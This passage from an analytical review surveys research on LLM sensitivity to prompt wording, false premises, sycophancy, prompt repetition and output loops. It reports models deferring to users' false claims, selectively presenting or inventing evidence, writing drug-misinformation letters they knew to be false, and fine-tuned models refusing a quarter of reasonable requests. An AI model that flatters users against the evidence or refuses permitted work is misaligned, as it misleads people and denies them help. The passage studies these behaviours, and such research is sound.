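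Averages can hide these changes completely. Suppose two templates each lead to 80 correct answers on 100 questions, and 70 of those are the same questions. Ten questions are then correct only under the first template and ten only under the second, so 20 verdicts change while accuracy stays at 80%. Two templates with 80% accuracy could disagree on anything from 0 to 40 of the questions. On MATH, the models ranked in almost the same order under every template, yet GPT-4.1-mini's verdict changed on 32% of the sampled questions. The MATH templates also used different solved examples, so wording may not account for all of these changes.

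Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested SimpleQA separately in *Same Question, Different Answers*, rewording the questions themselves. They gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question, again with greedy decoding. On the two factual benchmarks, four judge models marked the free-form answers, so rigid matching cannot explain the results there. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points and never by more than 7.3, but verdicts on individual questions changed much more. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority verdict over all the wordings, but the two verdicts differed on 23% of questions.

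That figure is hard to interpret because the judges could also mark an answer "not attempted". On SimpleQA, the same model's mismatch was 22% and its accuracy was about 1%, so nearly all of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. A user would notice such a change, but it isn't a loss of knowledge caused by rewording.

Some paraphrases also changed the question. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, human checkers agreed with the automatic test of equivalence for 92.4% of pairs. When Faghih and colleagues required a second model, GPT-5, to approve each paraphrase, mismatch on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, and only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3-8B. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for a third to a half of the instability in the two stronger models, but very little of it in Llama-3-8B.

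Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were generally more consistent. The mismatch on GSM8K fell from 17.7% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 4.1% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Writing out reasoning before the answer also improved consistency.

Added text can have the same effect as rewording. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) inserted meaningless pseudo-words into prompts and found that average performance usually stayed about the same while accuracy on particular questions rose or fell. Most of the instability came from the tenth of questions whose accuracy rose most and the tenth whose accuracy fell most. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable of the models tested without reasoning, so the effect is probably smaller in recent models than the figures from 2023 and 2024 suggest.

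### How much depends on the particular question

If one template were simply worse than another, it would lose correct answers and gain none. Sadrieh measured how far this is from what happens. His figure of 54% for the interaction between template and example, mentioned earlier, compares two gaps. The local gap is the difference between the best and worst template on a single example, averaged over all examples. The global gap is the difference between the best and worst template on the whole dataset. The interaction fraction is

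1 − (global gap) / (local gap)

In the example with 100 questions, 20 questions change verdict, so the local gap is 0.20. The global gap is zero, so the fraction is 100%. If the second template gets only 70 questions right, and the first template also gets all of those right, both gaps are 0.10 and the fraction is zero, because the first template is not worse on any question. If the second template still gets 70 right but shares only 65 of them with the first, 15 questions are correct only under the first and 5 only under the second. The local gap is then 0.20, the global gap is 0.10, and the fraction is 50%, close to Sadrieh's average.

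So comparing the best and worst templates on a dataset misses about half of the gap that appears on individual examples. The missed share averaged over 70% on ANLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and on WiC, where it decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. It was only 15% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, because a few templates did badly on nearly every example. Choosing a better template would help a lot on HellaSwag but much less on WiC.

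A high interaction fraction can arise even when no template suits any question better than another. The invented model from earlier has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly under each of ten templates, independently. On 100 questions, its local gap would be about 0.97 and its global gap about 0.14, for an interaction fraction of 86%. Arbitrary flips between nearly tied answers are enough to produce this. The fraction is also a ratio of extremes, not a share of statistical variance, although the thesis describes it as a share of variability.

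The 54% also has a scoring problem. Sadrieh scored answers with Rouge-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with its reference. This is a form of the strict matching that Hua and colleagues criticise, and it may make some individual answers look less stable than they are. He also fine-tuned all the models, some with methods designed to reduce prompt sensitivity, so the 54% average may not hold for ordinary chat models. The average was 66% for Qwen3-0.6B and 41% for Qwen3-8B.

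### Whether judges are sensitive to wording

A judge is also a language model with a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on how its instructions are worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested this in *JudgeSense*, in direct reply to the proposal to replace rigid scoring with judges. They gave 25 judge models 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. In one pair, the judge answers yes or no to whether a statement is "factually correct" in one version and "accurate" in the other.

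They also repeated each instruction unchanged, because a judge may contradict itself even on an identical prompt. The cost of rewording is then

(agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between identical repeats)

On average, rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points for factual accuracy and by 18.1 points for rating a summary's coherence from one to five. Much of the loss for coherence comes from the number of possible ratings. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five ratings to high and low, it fell to 7.4 points. The losses were smaller for choosing the more relevant of two passages (3.4 points) and the better of two responses (4.5 points). After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, the researchers could not establish that the loss in either of these two tasks exceeded 2 points, the level they had set as practically meaningful.

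No one independently checked that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement, and the experiment includes no OpenAI models. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tests two OpenAI models, but on only ten questions. Two versions of a judging prompt led to the same majority preference on eight of the ten questions for GPT-4o-mini and seven for GPT-4.1-mini. One version also added step-by-step instructions, so the prompts differed in more than wording.

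These results don't overturn the finding that judge scoring is steadier. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's instruction fixed across the templates for each benchmark. A different instruction might have raised or lowered all the scores, but the judge's sensitivity to its wording can't explain differences in scores between templates. Their judge also had a reference answer, which makes its task easier than deciding from memory whether a statement is true.

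The more relevant risk is that a judge reacts to the form of the answers, which does change with the template. A check on ARC-Challenge with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave one sign of this. For six of the seven models, the standard deviation was almost the same with either judge. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own.

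## Experiments with framing and false premises

Unlike a paraphrase, an added premise, opinion or demand can change what counts as a correct response, so the experimenter has to decide what is correct first. For example, the Great Sphinx of Giza stands west of the Nile. If a user asks whether it stands east of the river, the correct answer is no. If they ask why the Egyptians built it on the east bank, any reason would be wrong, and a correct response has to reject the premise. If they ask which bank it stands on and add that they believe it is the east bank, the correct answer is still the west bank, but it now contradicts the user.

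A correction can take many forms, so most of these experiments use a judge model to decide whether the response accepts or rejects the false claim.

### False premises

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, including the one about the Sphinx, into requests that assume the claim is true to five different degrees. The first is neutral and asks the model to verify the claim. The second mentions the claim tentatively. The third calls it widely accepted and asks for supporting evidence. The fourth asks for an article confirming it, and the fifth demands a report confirming it.

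They tested six models, first with reasoning (intermediate steps that the model writes before answering) switched off or kept to a minimum, then with more of it. They counted a response as correct if it disagreed with a false claim or agreed with a true one. The table gives the percentage of correct responses at the highest level of reasoning they tested.

| Model | False claims: neutral | False claims: premise asserted | False claims: report demanded | True claims: neutral | True claims: report demanded |
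|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78.8 | 63.4 | 29.6 | 63.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 80.0 | 69.5 | 55.2 | 57.5 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 78.9 | 67.9 | 52.9 | 66.9 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 79.2 | 66.7 | 63.3 | 68.6 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.7 | 74.5 | 60.7 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 | 76.4 | 58.8 | 80.3 | 91.4 |

Asserting the premise lowered accuracy on false claims by 8 to 15 points compared with the neutral request. The 95% confidence intervals extend about a point either side of each figure, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

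Accuracy fell further when the request demanded a report, but that request also changes the task. A model may treat it as a writing assignment, much like a request for one side of a debate. More pressure didn't always lower accuracy further. GPT-5 Mini rejected slightly more false claims when the user demanded a report (63.3%) than when the user asked for help with an article (61.4%).

Agreement rose for true claims as well as false ones, which can hide the effect in an average. Over all claims, Qwen 3 8B scored 68.2% with the neutral request and 67.3% with the demand for a report, even though the demand made it much more likely to agree with any claim. The directional measure from Kim and colleagues detects this kind of shift.

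Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 points. It made Qwen 3 8B more sceptical in general, raising its accuracy on false claims from 54.7% to 67.2% but lowering its accuracy on true ones from 76.8% to 69.8%. Reasoning also led models to take a side more often, which helps when they are right but makes their mistakes more persuasive.

Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim. In 43% of them, the model selected supporting facts, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented the evidence it had. In about 12%, it invented evidence, almost always after a request for an article or report. The researchers call the selective presentation deceptive. But a model told to argue for a claim would produce much the same text, so I am wary of inferring intent from it.

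### Confidence, tone and brevity

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models, none of them reasoning models, on a benchmark of the same name. The benchmark is in English, French and Spanish and comes from Giskard, a company that tests AI systems. One part presents 580 false or controversial claims about subjects such as conspiracy theories and alternative medicine. The user sounds unsure ("Could it be true that..."), confident ("Many people seem to agree that...") or very confident ("I firmly believe that..."). A response is correct if it rejects the claim or expresses uncertainty, as determined by a majority vote of three judge models. Confident wording significantly lowered the success rate of 10 of the 17 models, by up to 15%.

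The design leaves some doubt about the cause. For eight of the models, Le Jeune and colleagues count 227 responses to unsure wording and 353 to confident wording, and the counts for the other nine are only slightly lower. These add up to 580, so each claim apparently appeared in only one style. If the claims in the unsure group happened to be easier to reject, many models would have shown a drop together. The ten significant results are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent experiments would be.

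The results for the other seven models are also uncertain. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* describes Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Meta's Llama as resistant to this effect. But with groups of this size and a success rate of about 80%, chance alone can produce a gap of around 7 points, so a modest effect could easily have gone undetected.

The wordings differ in more than confidence. All the unsure ones ask a question, while several of the very confident ones state the claim. Others appeal to an authority, such as an extremely smart teacher or friends who are research scientists. Both differences may affect the models' responses. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments by Shaikh and colleagues in which models agreed with users substantially more after statements than after questions. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites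 work by Anagnostidis and Bulian in which explanations, authoritative sources and stated confidence all had an effect.

Adding "please" or an insult to a prompt gives no evidence about the facts, so the correct answer stays the same and an experimenter can compare accuracy, as in a paraphrase test. None of the experiments described here varies politeness alone, so they don't show whether rude prompts get better or worse answers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) reports that chatbots trained to sound friendlier were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, but this doesn't show how a model responds to a friendly user.

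Phare tests the effect of asking for short answers with 876 questions based on satirical material. One asks which country plans to deploy elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National, a French political party, wins the elections. A model answered that Italy would send them under a confidential agreement, which doesn't exist. Some prompts asked for a short answer, and others contained ordinary instructions or none. Asking for a short answer significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. As in the confidence experiment, each question seems to have appeared in only one condition.

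Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain why a premise is false. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and a short answer such as "there is no such plan" can still reject a false premise.

A model's sensitivity to requests for brevity did not reliably predict its sensitivity to confident wording. All three Claude models did significantly worse when asked to be brief, but confident wording had no significant effect on them. GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 Max and the original DeepSeek V3 were significantly affected by confident wording but not by requests for brevity.

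Giskard later added reasoning models and newer flagships in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025). GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted false information little or no better than their predecessors from about 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at rejecting false claims the user stated explicitly, but had no statistical advantage on leading questions and subtle false premises.

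Sathyanathan and colleagues did find that reasoning gave each of their six models a significant advantage on false claims, averaged over all five strengths. Their comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better because they changed its level within the same model, whereas Giskard compared models that also differ in training. But when the user asked for an article confirming a false claim, reasoning lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 68.1%.

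### Illogical medical requests

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, built their requests on facts that the models knew. Many drugs have a brand name and a generic name, such as Tylenol and acetaminophen, and in the group's earlier work the models had matched the two almost perfectly. In the new experiment, the researchers asked for a persuasive letter warning that a drug had new side effects and telling people to take its counterpart instead, although both names referred to the same drug.

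The experiment tested five models on 50 drug pairs at temperature 0. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter all 50 times, and Llama 3 8B wrote it 47 times. Llama 3 70B did best, but refused only 21 times.

Chen and colleagues then added hints to the prompt. Giving the model permission to refuse raised refusals from 0 to 31 out of 50 for GPT-4o and to 32 for GPT-4, but made little difference to the Llama models. Another hint, which emphasised recalling how the brand and generic names correspond, helped GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B most.

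The two hints worked best together. GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused and gave the correct reason 47 times out of 50. Llama 3 70B refused 46 times and GPT-4o-mini 31 times. Llama 3 8B also refused far more often, but in 33 cases it didn't give the correct reason, compared with 1 case before. With only 50 pairs, the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4 under the first hint isn't meaningful, but the rise from 0 to 47 is far too large to be noise.

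Permission to refuse adds no information about drugs, so its effect is good evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-4 had already learned that the names mean the same drug and followed the request anyway. The recall hint is harder to interpret because the methods section describes it as an instruction to recall the relationship between the names, but the discussion refers to telling the models that the names mean the same drug.

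The correct response is also slightly less clear than the paper assumes. Brand and generic versions of a drug have the same active ingredient but can differ in their inactive ones, so one version could in principle cause a side effect that the other doesn't. The letter would still be misinformation, because the prompt gives no evidence of such a difference.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples with suitable refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in those examples, refusals rose from 12 to 100 for GPT-4o-mini and from 30 to 99 for Llama 3 8B. Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed. But the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, such as ones based on real drug recalls, and the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance, but a tool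 that refuses a quarter or more of reasonable requests would frustrate its users.

### The user's stated opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user against the evidence, sometimes even on trivial facts. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes an experiment by Wei and colleagues in which a user's claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 drastically reduced performance on simple arithmetic. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants across four tasks. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* summarizes their conclusion that it probably came from how the models were trained. Developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly.

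Later experiments produced high rates, but these depend on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites one in which a simple statement of opinion led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time, with averages for seven model families ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites another, by Laban and colleagues, in which models changed 46% of their answers across ten models and seven tasks after being asked "are you sure?" Some of those answers might have changed if the original question had simply been asked again, so attributing all the changes to the challenge would require a repeated-question control like the one Bellibatlu and colleagues used for judge models.

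*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, where a model changes a correct answer to an incorrect one, from progressive sycophancy, where it changes an incorrect answer to a correct one. A model that always adopts the user's answer would score high on both.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. For the main experiments, they asked each question neutrally and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added a sentence supporting a wrong option, such as "I believe the answer is C", and counted how often the model switched to it. To make the suggestion plausible, they used the wrong option that another model rated most likely.

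All four models sometimes changed their answers to match an unsupported claim. They did this more often when the claim came from the user than when it came from an unspecified other person, but an expert or a textbook influenced them far more than the user did. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually adopted the source's.

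In half of the questions in a separate comparison, the model had first answered incorrectly and the user or source then suggested the correct option. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 21%, so current models from the same developer can differ widely. Because half of the suggestions were correct, Sonnet 5's figure doesn't measure how often it abandons correct answers. When suggestions came from credible sources, Sonnet 5 adopted 98% of them and Opus 5 adopted 27%.

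A switch to a wrong answer is not always unreasonable, because a user's opinion is some evidence. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the user's claim if it is true) / (probability of the same claim if the alternative is true)

Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives the right one a probability of 70% and the user's choice 10%. If users are right half the time and spread their mistakes evenly, they are 0.5 / (0.5/9) = 9 times as likely to choose an option when it is right as when another option is right. The odds of the user's choice against the model's rise from 1:7 to 9:7, so the model should switch. If users are right only 20% of the time, the ratio is 2.25 instead of 9, and the model should keep its answer. The experiment gave no information about the user's reliability, so there is no exact point at which agreement becomes excessive. When Shapira and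 colleagues did state a source's accuracy, as 20%, 50% or 90%, models followed the more accurate sources more often.

Opinions and personal decisions usually have no correct answer, so researchers measure agreement differently. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more considerations for the user's position than against it. The trend by release date since 2024 was slightly upward but not statistically significant (p = 0.136).

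### Missing knowledge or deference

When a model's answer agrees with a false claim in the prompt, the model may lack the relevant fact, or it may have the fact but follow the prompt anyway. Asking the same model a neutrally worded version of the question helps to separate these explanations. If it also gets the neutral version wrong, the framing may not have caused the error.

The results from Sathyanathan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much deference contributes to models' failures to reject false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16.0% of false claims when asked neutrally and 23.6% when the user asserted them. Even if all the neutral failures recurred, they would account for only about two thirds of the failures on asserted claims. Across the six models, at least 32% to 42% of the failures on asserted claims involved claims that the model had rejected when asked neutrally.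 When the user demanded a report, the minimum was between 43% and 70%. Missing knowledge and deference therefore both contribute, and deference matters more when the user demands a report.

Phare's design doesn't allow this separation, because each claim apparently appeared in only one style. The experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shapira and colleagues give stronger evidence for deference, because the former used facts the models knew and the latter kept only questions the models answered correctly.

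One correct answer to a neutral question is weak evidence that a model knows a fact. The answer may have been a guess, or the model's top two answers may have been nearly tied. Asking the neutral question in several wordings would show how consistently the model gives that answer. The difference between lacking a fact and deferring to the prompt is partly a matter of degree.

Researchers also disagree about why models defer. A common explanation is that training on human ratings teaches them to please the user. Shapira and colleagues argue that much of the deference comes from a general tendency to treat claims in the prompt as evidence. To test this, they told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would, and that only factual accuracy counted. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. They used a control task to check that the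 models could use the information about who would see the answer.

This is evidence against a strategy of pleasing whoever is watching, but training could still have produced the behaviour. A model trained to agree with users might keep agreeing even when the prompt says that no user will see the answer.

The results are the opposite on questions of judgement. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and compared their independent evaluations of moral dilemmas and unpopular opinions with their replies to the user. The replies were more agreeable or less committal. Both results may be right, because replying to someone about their own conduct is a different task from choosing a factual answer.

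Shapira and colleagues also tested whether agreeing with a user's unsupported claims and accepting correct suggestions from reliable sources share a mechanism in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each, they zeroed 1,000 weights that supported agreement with unsupported claims. That agreement fell and general performance hardly changed, but the models also accepted fewer correct suggestions. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original selection with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only part of their mechanism. A developer who makes a model less sycophantic should therefore also check whether it still accepts valid corrections.

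## Experiments with repeated prompts and repeated claims

Repetition adds no information, but it can change what a model does. Including the whole question twice in a prompt often improves the answer, and repeating a claim many times makes some models more likely to accept it. A model can also start repeating its own output and may never stop.

### Sending the whole prompt twice

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, put a second copy of the query directly after the first. They tested seven models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Lite, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and DeepSeek V3) on five standard benchmarks and two tasks of their own. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, they tried the question both before and after the answer options, for a total of 70 combinations of model and test.

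They compared the two prompts with McNemar's test, which ignores questions that both prompts got right or both got wrong. If b questions are correct only with the repeated prompt and c only with the single one, the statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

Leviathan and colleagues counted a difference between the repeated prompt and the original as a win or a loss if its p-value was below 0.1. When the models answered without reasoning first, the repeated prompt had 47 wins and no losses. If neither prompt were better, chance would produce three or four wins and as many losses.

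Some of these tests favour repetition. Leviathan and colleagues designed two of the tasks themselves to show its benefit. In one, the model receives a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. The two tasks account for 14 of the 70 combinations, and questions with the options first account for another 21. Even if repetition won all 35 of these, it must have won at least 12 of the other 35, where chance would give about two. So repetition helps with ordinary prompts, but perhaps much less consistently than the total of 47 wins suggests.

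The proposed cause is that the network processes each token without information from later tokens. If a prompt lists the options before the question, the network does not revise its processing of the options when it reaches the question. In a doubled prompt, the second copy of the options follows the first copy of the question, so the network processes the options again with the whole query available and can use this second version when answering.

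Several results fit this explanation. Repetition helped more when the options came first. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so length alone was not the cause. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports a more direct test, using prompts with a passage, then a question, then the options. Blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four benchmarks by 15.2 points. The block may also disrupt the network in other ways, but the drop suggests that models rely on the earlier text when they process the options.

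When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt mostly stopped helping, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. They point out that reasoning often begins by restating the question, so the model has already produced a second copy. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) describes the same behavior in reasoning models and links it to a shift of attention back to the details of the question. Inserting such a restatement helped two reasoning models but made no difference to a base model without reasoning training. Restating the question takes time because the model generates the text token by token. The network processes prompt tokens in parallel, so a second copy in the prompt usually added no measurable delay.

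The benefit of repeating a prompt may depend on the model. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), which covers 43 languages, found that repetition helped a GPT model without reasoning but not a Claude Haiku model. Leviathan and colleagues had found gains for every model they tested, including Claude 3 Haiku.

In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to questions about images, where the image normally comes first. Repeating both the image and the question improved the average score of all 12 models they tested. The gains were small, at 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. These gains stayed about the same when the models could reason first, but the gains from repeating only the text shrank. This also fits the attention explanation, because written reasoning can restate a question but cannot process the image again.

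However, some models also reasoned better when a blank image replaced the second copy. Zhang and colleagues found that the added positions can store information from the earlier image and question for later tokens to use. Extra computation at these positions may therefore explain part of the benefit for images, although adding full stops did not help with text.

### Repeated claims and the illusory truth effect

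People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, recount the first demonstration, by Hasher and colleagues in 1977. College students rated 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart, and gave higher ratings to repeated statements, both true and false. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth.

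Familiarity can also raise other ratings, such as how much people like something (the mere exposure effect). Researchers cannot tell the two effects apart if they measure only truth ratings.

In *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023) compared how 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants rated new and repeated statements. The simulations used text-davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Each participant first rated 32 statements for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful they were), on a scale from 1 to 6. They then rated another 32, half of which had appeared in the first round. The model had no memory between prompts, so the second prompt listed its earlier ratings.

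If r is a statement's average rating when new and r′ its average rating when repeated, Griffin and colleagues fitted

r′ = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The offset is the change in rating for a statement originally rated at the midpoint of the scale, and the tilt is how much that change depends on the original rating. For truth, the offset was 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for the model, though the model's interval ran from 0.22 to 0.95. The tilt was negative for both, at −0.15 and −0.18, so repetition raised the truth ratings of implausible statements most. For the model, the formula gives a rise of 0.81 points for a statement originally rated 2 and 0.27 for one rated 5. Ratings of interest, importance and sentiment showed no significant offset for either people or the model, so mere exposure does not explain the rise in truth ratings.

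Neither group gave higher truth ratings to statements it had already rated for truth. Griffin and colleagues count this as another similarity, but the cause may differ. The model's prompt included its earlier truth rating, so the model could have copied the number.

Bouleimen and colleagues used the same 100 statements with four newer models. They told each model to act as a social media user and showed it five feeds of four posts. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The models gave 336,000 ratings across all conditions. The table gives the average rating of repeated statements minus that of new ones.

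| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings, and that Qwen shows mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose more than its truth ratings. But truth ratings rose by about the same amount in both models. Gemma also rated repeated statements as more important and more cheerful, which neither the human participants nor GPT-3 had done. In a separate analysis at temperature 1, repetition raised Gemma's truth ratings by 0.87 points and its importance ratings by 0.88 for statements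 it would rate at the midpoint when new, so the effect was hardly specific to truth.

The differences between models are clearer. Repetition raised truth ratings by about a point in Gemma and Qwen, but not in GPT-5-nano. Llama's small increase is the least certain of the effects on truth ratings, because each run was repeated three times with almost identical results, so the 336,000 ratings contain much less information than the same number of independent ratings would.

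Both experiments compare statements the model has seen with statements it has not. Neither tests whether five copies have more effect than one.

### What happens as the number of copies grows

If a model treated every copy of a claim as new evidence, enough copies would change any answer. If each copy multiplied the odds that the claim is true by 2.25, as in the earlier example of an unreliable user, five copies would multiply them by about 58.

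Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, studied prompts that contain a question, N copies of a sentence asserting an answer, and a cue to respond. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the network's internal state at the end of the prompt approaches a limit as N grows, so the next-token probabilities also converge.

This happens because attention computes a weighted average. In a simplified example, the question has a total weight of 10 before normalisation and each copy of the claim adds 1. The copies then receive 50% of the attention when there are 10 of them, 91% when there are 100 and 99% when there are 1,000. The average moves towards what the copies contribute but cannot go past it. The proof extends this argument through all the layers by showing that late copies end up with nearly identical internal states. It assumes, among other things,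 an unlimited context window and a particular method of encoding token positions.

To predict whether an answer will change, Hu and colleagues track the gap

g(N) = (score of the asserted answer) − (score of the original answer)

The asserted answer eventually overtakes the original if the gap g settles above zero, but further repetition cannot make this happen if g settles below zero. Some answers change after one or two copies and others only after many. The gap can also come close to its limit early, after which more copies have little effect, which Hu and colleagues call saturation.

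They describe the limit as dependent on the question. But in their proof, as in the simplified example, the question's share of attention shrinks towards zero, so the question could affect the limit only through the wording of the repeated sentence and the choice of the two answers to compare. An answer that survives 1,000 copies of the sentence may therefore survive because the question still receives some attention, and not because the answer would withstand unlimited repetition.

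Hu and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The next-token probabilities did level off as N increased. At 1,000 copies, at least 87% of layers had settled by the loosest criterion, but the share ranged from 34% to 95% by the strictest. They then estimated the limit of g and used its sign to predict whether each answer would change. The average accuracy of these predictions was between 80% and 86%, depending on the number of copies and on whether the original and asserted answers were correct.

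These predictions are less impressive than they look. The estimate uses internal states from a run with the same number of copies as the run it predicts, so it is closer to a reconstruction of the result than a forecast. The scores also suggest that the method rarely identified resistant answers. Hu and colleagues report F1, which for predictions of a change is

F1 = 2 × (correctly predicted changes) / (2 × (correctly predicted changes) + errors)

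With 500 copies and two wrong answers to choose between, Falcon3-3B-Base had an accuracy of 67.9% and an F1 of 80.9%. If the F1 is for predicting changes, the method made almost no correct predictions of resistance, and always predicting a change would have done at least as well. Correct predictions of resistance were also rare for four of the other five models. The experiment is much stronger evidence that outputs settle than that this method can predict which answers will resist change.

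Even if a model's output approaches a limit as repetitions increase, it may not move steadily towards that limit. In *When More Becomes Less*, Wang (2026) put up to 30 copies of a word in a prompt and measured the probability that the model would produce the word again. Immediately after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off at about 20 copies. When a new clause followed the copies, the probability usually rose and then fell as the number of copies increased. For Qwen2.5-14B, it averaged 22.3% after 3 copies and 6.5% after 30.

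Wang reports a decline in all 13 models, but the main measure makes such a result almost inevitable. The measure is each word's highest probability at any number of copies minus its probability at 30 copies, so it can never be negative. The average curves are better evidence, and 12 of the 13 peaked before 30 copies.

### Loops in the model's own output

Users have told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, but models also sometimes repeat themselves without being asked. Once a sentence has appeared several times in the output, another copy is a likely continuation, and each new copy makes the next more likely. Greedy decoding has no random variation to break the pattern.

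In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, every reasoning model looped on some problems. The rate was 76% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter version. Most models looped more on harder problems. For example, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest.

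OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses overall, although it was trained on the outputs of QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4%. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more than the original, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. In one case, they took OpenThinker3's text from just before its final loop and had QwQ-32B continue it, again with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made progress, so the preceding text did not make a loop inevitable.

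To study how such errors cause loops, they trained small networks to find a path through a simple graph. At each step in the training examples, the path moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. At one junction with five branches, the network could not learn which was correct, so it tended to split the 0.7 evenly, giving each branch 0.14. Returning to the start still had probability 0.3, so greedy decoding favoured it even though the training examples usually move forward. The equivalent in a reasoning model would be restating a known fact because the next step in the proof is hard to find.

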